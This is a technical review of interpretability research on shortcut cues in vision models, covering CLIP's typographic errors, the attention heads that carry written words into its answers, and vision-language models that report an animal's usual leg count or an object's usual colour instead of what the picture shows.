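Searching for errors won't reveal a shortcut if the available pictures contain no exceptions to it. If every photograph of a fire truck includes firefighters, and no other photograph does, a network that detects firefighters will never make a mistake on these photographs. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) looks for the shortcut in the network's weights instead. Its method, BEE, uses CLIP's shared space for images and words.

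1. BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. The weights for each class start as CLIP's vector for the class name, such as "fire truck".
2. Training moves these weights towards whatever helps to predict the label, including other things that often appear in the photographs.
3. A captioning model describes the training images, and BEE extracts words and phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary of word relations remove those that refer to one of the classes.
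4. BEE scores each remaining phrase by its similarity to the trained weights of a class, minus its similarity to the class it matches least. The phrases with the highest scores are the suspected shortcuts.

One suspected shortcut for the class "fire truck" was "firemen". To test this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl" and 1,000 from "firemen and a peafowl". A version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but in only 5.3 percent of the second, and labelled 93.4 percent of the second set "fire truck".

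Such a large change makes "firemen" a very plausible shortcut, but the two prompts also differ in other ways. Adding people probably makes the bird smaller, and an image generator may add hoses or red equipment along with the firemen. Pictures of a peafowl with gardeners would be a better comparison. Alavi found that this kind of control matters. When he compared suspected shortcuts with a baseline of trivial pixel changes, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, also seemed to affect the network. None did when he used placebo edits as the baseline.

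BEE also depends on language in two ways. It could miss a faint watermark because a caption is unlikely to mention one. Whether a cue counts as legitimate also depends largely on whether a phrase refers to a class, although a cue can be legitimate for other reasons. For example, firefighters are quite good evidence that a partly hidden red vehicle is a fire truck.

### Finding and disabling a shortcut feature

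BEE examines the weights of the final classifier. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces a cue through the layers before that classifier. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can often describe what activates these entries, which are called features. Kim and colleagues examined by hand about 6,600 features from layers throughout three vision transformers.

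To explain an answer, the method selects the few features in the last layer that most affect the score of the chosen class. It then selects the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and continues back to the first layer. The result is a circuit, a small set of linked features. The method estimates each effect from gradients, which is much faster than disabling features one at a time but only approximate.

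They tested the circuits by intervention. Keeping only a circuit's features and setting all others to their typical values preserved 94 percent of the class score in a standard vision transformer, compared with 30 percent for random circuits, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Disabling a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its features in later layers by 55 percent, compared with 36 percent in random circuits. The selected features therefore account well for the answer, but the evidence for the links between them is weaker.

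The circuit for an image of a freight car included features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet, but it isn't part of what makes something a freight car. Kim and colleagues disabled the graffiti feature and a suspicious feature in each of six other classes. They found each feature using only one image.

They then tested whether the network could tell real members of a class from pictures that contain only the misleading cue, such as graffiti on a wall. They measured the probability that a real freight car, for example, gets a higher "freight car" score than a picture of graffiti alone. Averaged over the seven classes, this probability rose from 85.4 to 90.4 percent, which removed about a third of the wrong orderings. An existing method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 91.7 percent.

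Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent, but this could hide a large drop in the seven classes, which make up just 0.7 percent of the images. If the whole loss fell on them, their accuracy would have dropped by about 14 points. Measuring accuracy on those classes alone would be a more sensitive check for damage. Disabling the wheel feature would be another useful comparison, because if this improved the separation from graffiti just as much, the gain would not be specific to the shortcut.

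Earlier research had reported misleading cues in all seven classes, so Kim and colleagues knew roughly what to look for. In a class that nobody suspects, someone would first have to recognise that one of the circuit's features is irrelevant to the object, and the circuit doesn't show which features are irrelevant.

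## Written words that override the object in CLIP

Written words can mislead CLIP about many kinds of object, whereas the graffiti on freight cars misleads a network about one class. Researchers have traced CLIP's error back to particular attention heads.

### The apple and the iPod

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. They called such pictures typographic attacks, though a shop sign or product label could cause the same error by accident.

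Goh and colleagues studied individual neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP and found some that respond to both an object and related text, which they called multimodal neurons. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and when dollar signs appeared on a picture of a poodle, CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. If a word and an object activate the same neuron, later layers may have trouble distinguishing them. But dollar signs probably change the activity of many neurons at once, so this result doesn't show that the piggy bank neuron caused the wrong label.

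Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found that the written word and the visible object can be separated in CLIP's image vector. They did this by learning a matrix that projects the vector into a new space. Because the matrix acts on the finished vector, this result doesn't show which parts of the encoder add the word to it. Later studies use the paper's test set of 180 pictures with misleading sticky notes.

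### When the word becomes readable

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of the model that let written words override the object. They studied five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. Besides the patch vectors, these encoders have a vector called the class token. Attention heads carry information from the patches to the class token, and its final state becomes the image vector. A written word can therefore change CLIP's answer only if information about it reaches the class token.

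To find out when that happens, they used linear probes, the simple classifiers with which Hermann and colleagues looked for shape and texture inside ResNet-50. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

where **h** is the activation vector, and training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant *b*. A probe with high accuracy shows that the information is there in an easily readable form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information could be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

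Hufe and colleagues took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer, they trained two probes on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the written word. The object became readable gradually, while the word was hard to read in the first half of the layers and then became readable quite suddenly. By the last layer, the word probe was over 99 percent accurate in every model. Accuracy went up after attention layers and tended to go down after feed-forward layers, so they searched for the cause among the attention heads.

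### Finding and disabling the heads

They first scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. If *A*ₜ(*x*) is the attention that the class token pays to patch *t* of picture *x*, the score is

*T* = Σₓ [ (sum of *A*ₜ(*x*) over patches with text) / (sum of *A*ₜ(*x*) over all patches) ]

Suppose that in one picture, a head directs 40 percent of the class token's attention to the token itself, 45 percent to patches with text and 15 percent to other patches. Patches receive 60 percent of the attention in total, so the picture adds 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 to the head's score. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the layers.

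All 10,000 photographs used for scoring had the text at the bottom centre, so a head that just attends to the bottom of pictures would also score well. The next stage partly guards against this by using pictures with text in random places. It tests each head's effect on the answer by ablation, which means disabling an internal component to see whether a behaviour needs it.

1. Take the head with the highest score and set its contribution to the class token to zero. Its contributions to the patches stay as they were.
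2. Measure accuracy on pictures with a misleading word. If it hasn't improved, switch the head back on and try the next one.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary pictures. If it is a full percentage point or more below the original model's, switch the head back on and stop.
4. Otherwise leave the head disabled and go on down the list. Stop after ten heads in a row that bring no improvement.

The table shows the results in percent. The blurring column is a comparison in which a text detector found the word and a filter blurred it, with all heads left on. Word recognition means looking at a picture of text and choosing the right word from a short list.

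| Model | Heads disabled | Object accuracy with misleading word | Same, heads disabled | Same, word blurred instead | Change on ordinary pictures | Word recognition, before and after disabling heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
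| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

These are small fractions of each model's heads. Hufe and colleagues give the largest as 10.1 percent, for ViT-L, but they base this on a total of 288 heads. ViT-L has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384, so the share is more likely about 7.6 percent.

The improvement on photographs of real objects with sticky notes ranged from 9 to 31 points. In a CLIP-based model for skin lesions, misleading words lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and disabling heads raised it to 81.4 percent.

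Blurring the word worked better than disabling heads in every model. Hufe and colleagues fairly reply that blurring has to be repeated for every picture and explains nothing about the model. But blurring also helps measure how much harm comes from the model reading the word. A word can lower accuracy by covering part of the object, and no change to the heads would undo that. Blurring leaves the same area covered, so the accuracy it restores roughly estimates the harm done by reading. By this measure, disabling eight heads in ViT-B removed 92 percent of the harm. In ViT-G, disabling 29 heads removed only 67 percent, so the word must still affect the answer through other heads, perhaps ones left on because of the accuracy limit.

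### Turning the heads up and down

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the selected heads gradually. They fixed the share of attention that the class token pays to itself at a value α and divided the rest among the patches in their original proportions:

attention to patch *t* = (1 − α) × *A*ₜ / (sum of *A* over all patches)

In the example head, setting α to 0 would raise the share for patches with text from 45 to 75 percent, and setting it to 1 would leave no share for any patch of the picture.

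The published text says that raising α weakens the effect of the written word, but the figure caption says that it strengthens the effect. The text is correct, because in the formula a higher α leaves less attention for the patches. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, ran a similar experiment on heads they had selected themselves, and the word interfered most at α = 0 and least at α = 1. This graded effect is better evidence than a single on-off comparison that attention to the picture in these heads carries the word into the answer.

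The heads seem to make a similar adjustment on their own. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head, head 5 in layer 6, pays more attention to the patches when a picture contains text. Ranking pictures by this attention alone places a picture with added text above an ordinary one in 88.7 percent of random pairs. Many of the ordinary pictures with high values contained watermarks or copyright tags. A linear classifier trained to make the same distinction was correct on every test picture, but it classified many photographs with real writing as having no text because it had relied on superficial features of the added text.

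### Two other searches for the same route

If the heads that Hufe and colleagues found are *the* mechanism, other methods should find them too. Two studies from 2026 searched for the mechanism in OpenCLIP models in different ways.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for connections instead of heads. A connection is what one component, such as an attention head, contributes to the input of a later one. They ran the model on a picture with a misleading word and on the same picture without it. Then they replaced the activation passing along each connection, one at a time, with the activation from the word-free run, a technique called activation patching. They discarded a connection if this hardly changed the written word's score. The remaining connections formed the circuit.

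They didn't switch the circuit off. For each component in it, they calculated the average difference **v** between its activations with and without the word, and then removed the part of a new activation **h** that points in this direction:

**h**′ = **h** − *s* × max(0, *c*) × **v**, where *c* = (**h** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

The strength *s* sets how much to remove. When one large word lay over the picture, answers naming that word fell from 39.1 to 2.8 percent. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because Żukowska and colleagues reported results at the strength that cut such answers by 90 percent. The changes in accuracy are more informative. Accuracy rose from 34.7 to 50.0 percent on pictures with the large word and fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent on ordinary pictures. When the circuit came from pictures with text around the border, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by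 seven points.

Liu and colleagues wanted to find text heads without using class labels, and objected that a head can attend to text without passing on the text's content. They therefore trained a sparse dictionary for each head, similar to the sparse autoencoders described earlier, and examined which pictures activate each feature. Features for objects respond to pictures that look alike, such as photographs of Siamese cats. Features for text respond to book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common except writing. A feature's "clarity score" is the average similarity between the CLIP image vectors of the pictures that activate it most. Liu and colleagues classify a head as a text head if its features have unusually low clarity for its layer.

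A second score measures how much a feature's activation depends on the patches with text:

text attribution = *a*(text) / (*a*(text) + *a*(rest))

Here *a* is the average influence of a patch on the feature, estimated from gradients. This score requires pictures with text in a known place, and Liu and colleagues set its threshold using a small sample of pictures with misleading words, so only the clarity score needs no labels at all.

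The clarity score became much worse at predicting which heads matter when Liu and colleagues calculated it on pictures that each carried one of five words. In ViT-B, the correlation between a head's score and the effect of disabling it fell from 0.61 to 0.17. CLIP gives pictures with the same word similar vectors, which makes a text feature look like an object feature, so the error being studied also distorted the score. With vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without language, the correlation was 0.59.

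| | What it assumes | What it selects | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufe and colleagues | Heads that carry the word attend to it; labelled pictures are available | Heads writing to the class token | Second half of the layers |
| Żukowska and colleagues | A picture with and without the word differs only in what matters | Connections between components | Throughout; early layers are enough |
| Liu and colleagues | Text features respond to otherwise unrelated pictures | Heads writing to the class token | Last fifth of the layers only |

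All three methods greatly reduce the error by changing a small part of the network, but it isn't clear that they change the same part. In ViT-B, the text heads that Liu and colleagues show are in layers 10 and 11, the last two. Their search didn't cover head 5 in layer 6, which topped the earlier ranking. Żukowska and colleagues found that steering only the connections into early layers was enough, although the word is barely readable from the class token there. Neither of the 2026 studies reports how much its selection overlaps with the heads found by Hufe and colleagues, and Żukowska and colleagues used a differently trained model with larger patches.

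All three could still be right if the model processes the word in stages. Early layers might assemble letters into words within the patch vectors, which Hufe and colleagues didn't probe. Heads in the middle and last layers could then copy those words to the class token. Blocking any of these stages would reduce the error. A test would be to disable head 5 in layer 6 and check whether the heads in layers 10 and 11 still copy the word. If they do, there are several parallel routes.

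Disabling the heads that Liu and colleagues chose by clarity repairs the models better than disabling those of Hufe and colleagues. On the sticky-note pictures of Materzyńska and colleagues, average accuracy over five models was 45.6 percent with no intervention, 63.7 with Hufe and colleagues' heads disabled (70.7 by their own figures) and 82.4 with Liu and colleagues' heads disabled. Some of the extra gain may come from accepting a larger loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the largest model, disabling Liu and colleagues' heads lowered that accuracy by 3.3 points, well beyond the limit that Hufe and colleagues had set. Disabling a head only when its output was unusually large for an ordinary picture cut this loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit.

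Even the circuits from a single method can vary. Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the connections a network uses to recognise an object class, with new pictures of that class each time. Two circuits typically shared 60 to 80 percent of their combined connections, and the connections starting at attention heads were the least stable. The researchers take this variation as a sign that the network has several overlapping ways to do the same thing.

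### Do the heads only read?

Ablation shows that the selected heads contribute to the error, and disabling random heads corrects it much less reliably. The ablation results don't rule out that the selected heads do more than read text.

Liu and colleagues replaced the words in the pictures they used to score heads with scrambled letter shapes, and the ranking of heads in ViT-B barely changed (correlation 0.98). The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, even if it doesn't spell a word. Borders without writing worked poorly for identifying which heads matter in ViT-H, but almost as well as real words in ViT-B, so some of ViT-B's "text heads" may respond to borders or to other things that stand out.

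The most obvious loss is in word recognition, which fell by 12 to 31 points in the models that Hufe and colleagues modified. They advise against using these models where text matters. The modified ViT-bigG still chose the right word more than half the time, so other components must carry some information about the text. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the loss in word recognition.

Most of the other tests involved naming objects, and the losses on those were small. The largest that Hufe and colleagues found was 1.7 points, when ViT-L had to tell types of aircraft apart. The model may have lost a legitimate cue, since aircraft often have writing on them, or the disabled heads may also help with fine visual detail. If blurring the writing lowered the original model's score by a similar amount, the lost cue would be the more likely explanation.

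The repair doesn't transfer well to vision-language models, where the language model usually receives the patch vectors and can get the written word directly from them. Liu and colleagues set the entire output of selected heads to zero in the vision encoders of three model families from 2025. On the easiest set of questions about pictures with misleading text, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 52.3 percent for Gemma-3 12B and from 74.1 to 75.8 percent for Qwen3-VL 8B, but hardly changed for InternVL3.5 8B.

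### Why the word wins

None of these experiments explains why CLIP learned to give written words so much weight. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, attributed the weakness to training on images and text together, as the news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. This is plausible because captions on the internet often repeat what is written in the picture, such as the name on a product, and a model that can read will match those pairs more easily. The written word is a legitimate cue for matching images to captions, but it becomes a shortcut when somebody uses CLIP to identify an object and the writing doesn't match it.

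The choice of labels may also cause part of the error. An apple with a note saying "iPod" does match the text "iPod" to some extent. Better-worded labels considerably reduced such errors, so the image vector must still contain information about the apple.

Hufe and colleagues offer a little evidence that text in training images affects how a model represents written words. They report that a probe could decode written words more easily from the activations of a chest X-ray model than from those of the similar skin-lesion model. They suggest this is because the X-ray model's training images contained text, since X-rays often carry an "R" to mark the patient's right side. But the two models were trained on entirely different kinds of images, and a heading in the paper's own figure gives the opposite result. The probe also measures only how easily a word can be decoded, not whether it overrides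 the object.

A full explanation would have to account for why some words override the object far more often than others. In tests by Żukowska and colleagues, the word "orange" in large letters changed the answer to "orange" in 56.5 percent of pictures, while "wing" changed it to "wing" in only 1.7 percent. If training is responsible, the words that most often change the answer should be those that captions most often repeat from the picture. A more direct test would be to train CLIP twice on the same pictures, once with the original captions and once with captions rewritten to leave out any visible text. The second model should make far fewer of these errors, and researchers could check whether it develops heads for reading at all.

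## Stored knowledge against what the image shows

A vision-language model shown a picture of a five-legged dog will often answer that the dog has four legs. Nothing in the picture indicates the number four, so it must come from the model's training or from a failed attempt to count. In CLIP's mistake with the apple and the iPod note, by contrast, the wrong answer was written in the picture.

At least four explanations are possible. The vision encoder might not register the extra leg. The model might register every leg but be bad at counting. The word "dog" in the question might prompt the answer "four" regardless of the picture. Or the model might recognise a dog in the picture and give the number of legs dogs normally have. This learned heuristic would be hard to notice in ordinary use because it gives the right answer for almost every dog.

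### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals, and kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear. The set contains 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. They then asked five leading VLMs of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were right 2.1 percent of the time and gave the animal's usual number of legs 94 percent of the time. They made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. GPT-5, released later that year, got 4.8 percent of the altered animals right.

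The question doesn't name the animal, so the models must have got the usual number some other way. Naming the subject can still lower accuracy. The study also covers altered logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Average accuracy over all seven kinds of picture fell from 17.1 to 12.6 percent when the researchers wrote the subject's name above each picture.

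People have little trouble seeing the extra legs when they have time to look. In a test with 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds gave the correct number of legs for 94 percent of the altered animals. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were correct for only 50 percent, and gave the animal's usual number for 34 percent. So people also fall back on what they know about animals when they get only a glimpse.

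Whether the models detect the extra leg is harder to establish. Making the pictures three times as wide raised average accuracy only from 15.4 to 18.3 percent, so low resolution is probably not the main problem. Vo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the vision encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95 percent accuracy, while the complete model answered "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged mammals. This suggests that the encoder represents the extra leg. However, the image generator had edited the five-legged pictures, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing.

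The same model did badly even when the objects had no usual number. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, the probe was 99 percent accurate but the complete model was only 66 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. Poor counting is therefore part of the explanation, at least for this model.

### The yes-or-no question and the background

Vo and colleagues also asked questions that don't require the model to produce a number, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models answered correctly for every original picture, but for only 25 percent of the altered ones. The researchers say this confirms that the models can't tell the two versions apart.

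The correct answer, however, was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore produce the same pattern of results whatever the pictures showed. VLMs do have this tendency, so Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, left yes-or-no questions out of their tests. Asking "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" about the altered pictures would help separate the two explanations, because a model that tends to say "yes" would be right and a model that relies on the usual number would still be wrong.

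Vo and colleagues used a segmentation tool to remove the background from photographs. For flags, boards and other drawn pictures, they removed the surroundings or made them very different. Averaged over the seven kinds of picture, accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 76 to 35 percent. They conclude that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer.

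That is a plausible reading, but models that stopped giving the usual number often still answered incorrectly. Other wrong answers rose from 7 percent of all answers before the change to 27 percent after it, an increase equal to roughly half of the drop in usual answers.

Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini a labelled example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, along with a hint that the animal in the test picture had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97 to 13 percent, but accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 percent. The remaining 79 percent of answers were other wrong numbers. If the model had been counting correctly but reporting the usual number, accuracy should have risen much more.

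With the same help, GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5 to 60.8 percent. This doesn't show that it could count the legs all along, because the help nearly gave away the answer. The only unusual number in the examples was five, and a model that always answered "five" without looking at the picture would have scored 75 percent.

Models trained to point at objects did much better. Moondream-2B, which gives the coordinates of each leg it finds, was right about 74 percent of the altered animals despite having only two billion parameters. When Molmo-72B pointed before answering, it was right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent overall. Molmo-72B chose when to point, so the pictures where it pointed may have been easier. Still, these results show that a VLM can count the legs of the altered animals, and that a procedure which requires finding each leg avoids most of the error.

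### CounterCount

The animals in the 2025 study all had one extra leg, and the models it tested are now old. Alzahrani and colleagues built a broader test from 554 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other shows a subject with the wrong number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels or a spider with four legs. They checked every pair by hand and marked where the counted parts are. They then asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, how many of the part the subject has, and gave them four answers to choose from.

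Average accuracy was 91.6 percent on normal pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on altered ones. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 64.6 percent.

People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Each picture was scored by the majority vote of 25 people, so these figures show that the right answer is visible but overstate how well one person does. If each person were right only 70 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of 25 would still be right 98 percent of the time. Unlike the models, the participants had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect odd animals.

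The models gave the usual number for 39.1 percent of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4 percent, so the usual number made up 77 percent of errors. Because it was always one of the four options, a model choosing at random among the wrong answers would have picked it a third of the time. The options can't explain the rest, since the usual number still made up 74 percent of errors when the models had to complete a sentence without any options.

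Alzahrani and colleagues tested the competing explanations by changing the question, the picture or the model's processing. The table gives the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points, when the models chose from four options.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Usual-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word ("parrot" with "animal") | 16 | almost none | almost none |
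| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The renaming test is strong evidence against the idea that the name in the question causes the error. Some general words still suggest the usual answer, as "human" suggests five fingers. But "animal" should make two a less obvious answer for a parrot's legs, and the results still hardly changed.

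Blurring everything except the parrot's legs tests whether recognising the parrot makes the model give the usual number of legs. If it does, blurring should make the model more likely to count the legs. The improvement fits this prediction, but blurring also shows the model where to look. A thin outline around the legs, with the rest of the picture left sharp, would also show it where to look without making the parrot harder to recognise. If the outline worked as well as blurring, the gain wouldn't be evidence about recognition.

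The warning raised accuracy almost as much as it reduced usual answers. If the models had avoided the usual number and guessed among the other three options, the 4.8-point reduction would have raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. So on at least some pictures, the models probably had the information to answer correctly and didn't use it. These are net changes, so some individual answers may have changed in the opposite direction.

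Reasoning helped only slightly, even with a budget of 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments). This result comes from one run of each model with random sampling. The 2025 study had found that longer reasoning improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which it was associated with lower accuracy. The models may start with the usual number and then produce reasoning that leads to it, but neither result shows whether they do.

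The attention test followed from a correlation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the position that produces the answer paid 35 percent more attention to the counted parts when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20 percent. This could mean that a lack of attention causes the error, or only that conspicuous parts both attract attention and are easy to count. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore intervened by multiplying the attention weight of the counted parts by α, either 2 or 3, in selected heads. If those parts originally receive 10 percent of a head's attention, α = 3 gives

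new share = (3 × 0.10) / (3 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.25

Some settings also removed all attention to the rest of the picture. The 3.3-point gain is an average across models, using the best of 12 settings for each. The researchers chose those settings using the same results, so they acknowledge that the gain is an upper bound. Random variation alone would make the best of 12 settings look somewhat helpful. The smallest gain, 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B, amounts to five pictures.

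Together, these tests weakly favour recognition of the subject as the trigger. Blurring and the warning each removed only about an eighth of the usual answers. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that a leg or a feather can reveal a bird even when the rest is blurred, so one would expect such an imperfect test to show only a weak effect.

Model size doesn't help decide the matter. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open models from 2024 and 2025 gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones, which fits the idea that models with more stored knowledge rely on it more. But in most of the families Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models gave the usual answer less often. Larger models may both know more about dogs and be better at counting legs, and which of these affects the answer more can change from one generation to the next.

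### When a miscount looks like stored knowledge

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be spread over different numbers. This isn't quite right, because small miscounts are more common than large ones and many altered pictures differ from normal ones by a single part. A model that counts a dog's five legs but misses one will answer "four", and so will a model that doesn't count at all. In the 2025 study, every altered animal had one extra leg, so missing one leg would always produce the usual number.

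Pictures with missing parts separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts for a dog.

| Legs in the picture | Model misses one leg | Model counts one too many | Model gives the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In CounterCount, the models gave the usual number for 64 to 67 percent of pictures with parts removed and for 22 to 36 percent of pictures with parts added, depending on how many parts had changed. If overlooking parts were the main cause of the errors, the usual number should instead be common when parts were added and rare when they were removed.

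Overlooked parts therefore can't explain most of these errors. Counting one part too many could explain some of the answers about three-legged dogs, but not an answer of four for a dog with two legs. The rate of usual answers also varied by only three points with the number of parts removed. If the errors came from miscounting by one, they should have become much rarer as more parts were removed.

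The comparison is imperfect because the added and removed parts belong to different subjects. A cat has only one tail, so changing the number usually means adding tails, while a spider has eight legs that can be removed. Models might rely on the usual number more for spider legs than for cat tails, whether parts are added or removed. A question such as "How many red cheeks does this Pikachu have?" also implies that there are some, which could make models less likely to answer "zero". A model may also treat a missing leg as hidden behind the others, which is a reasonable inference. The best comparison would use the same animals in the same poses, once with a leg added and once with a leg removed.

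Counting ability also matters. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69 percent with two parts to 20 percent with seven or more. Accuracy showed no such decline on normal pictures, which suggests that the models often get those answers without counting. The two explanations may also work together. A model might fall back on the usual number when it has trouble counting, as people did when they saw an animal for a fifth of a second. That would explain why models gave the usual number for 73 percent of altered pictures of insects and other crawling creatures but only 9 percent of those of houses, because a bug's legs are numerous and thin, while chimneys are few and easy to see. However, strong expectations about legs and weak ones about chimneys would produce the same difference.

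### Activation patching and the restoration score

The behavioural tests don't show how a usual answer arises inside the model. To study this, researchers have mostly used colour, which is simpler than number. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. It covers five VLMs from three families, with three to ten billion parameters.

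The five models answered two questions about each picture, one about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry here?") and one about stored knowledge ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). All five answered the first kind correctly at least 86 percent of the time. They answered the second kind correctly more than 90 percent of the time when the picture showed a normal red strawberry, but only 18 to 56 percent of the time when it showed a blue one, and their typical mistake was to say "blue".

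Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that select between the two colours. This method, which Żukowska and colleagues applied to CLIP, swaps activations between runs. Here the runs use the same picture and differ only in the question.

1. Show the model the blue strawberry and ask about its usual colour. The model answers "red". This is the receiving run.
2. Show the same picture and ask about the colour here. The model answers "blue". Save the output of every attention head at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer. This is the donor run.
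3. Repeat the receiving run, but replace the output of one head with its saved output from the donor run.
4. Check how far the model's preference has moved from "red" towards "blue".

The preference is a difference between two logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities:

*D* = logit("red") − logit("blue")

The restoration score expresses the effect of the replacement as a share of the whole difference between the two runs:

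*R* = (*D* after patching − *D* in receiving run) / (*D* in donor run − *D* in receiving run)

Suppose the logits are as follows.

| Run | "Red" | "Blue" | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run ("usually") | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Donor run ("here") | 8 | 13 | −5 |
| Receiving run with head A replaced | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Receiving run with head B replaced | 12 | 10 | 2 |

For head A, *R* = (−1 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.5, so patching this one head moves the preference halfway to the donor run's. For head B, *R* = (2 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.125. A score of 0 means the patch has no effect, 1 means it fully reproduces the donor run's preference, and a negative score means it strengthens the original preference.

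Replacing head A also changes the answer to "blue", but a score of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a change. If *D* had been 6 in the receiving run and −2 in the donor run, a score of 0.5 would have meant a drop only to 2, and the answer would still have been "red". Lietzow and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of pictures for which the answer changes.

### The heads that bring in the usual colour

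Lietzow and colleagues patched every head in both directions and selected those whose restoration scores differed from the average by more than two standard deviations. This selected 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the heads, mostly in the second half of each network. A cut-off of two standard deviations will always select a small minority (4.6 percent in a normal distribution), so the low percentage isn't much of a finding in itself.

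The more important result came from ablation. Lietzow and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero at the last position, except for those that worked against the patched direction. The last two columns of the table show how often this changed the answer from the expected colour to the competing one.

| Model | Heads disabled | Share of all heads | Flipped when asked the usual colour | Flipped when asked the colour here |
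|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 1.6% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 2.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 2.3% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 3.8% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 1.8% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these few heads, the models mostly report the colour in the picture, whichever question they are asked. Disabling the heads that worked against the patched direction flipped at most 19 percent of the answers about usual colours, so the effect isn't simply due to damaging the model. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models follow the picture by default and that stored knowledge has to override this.

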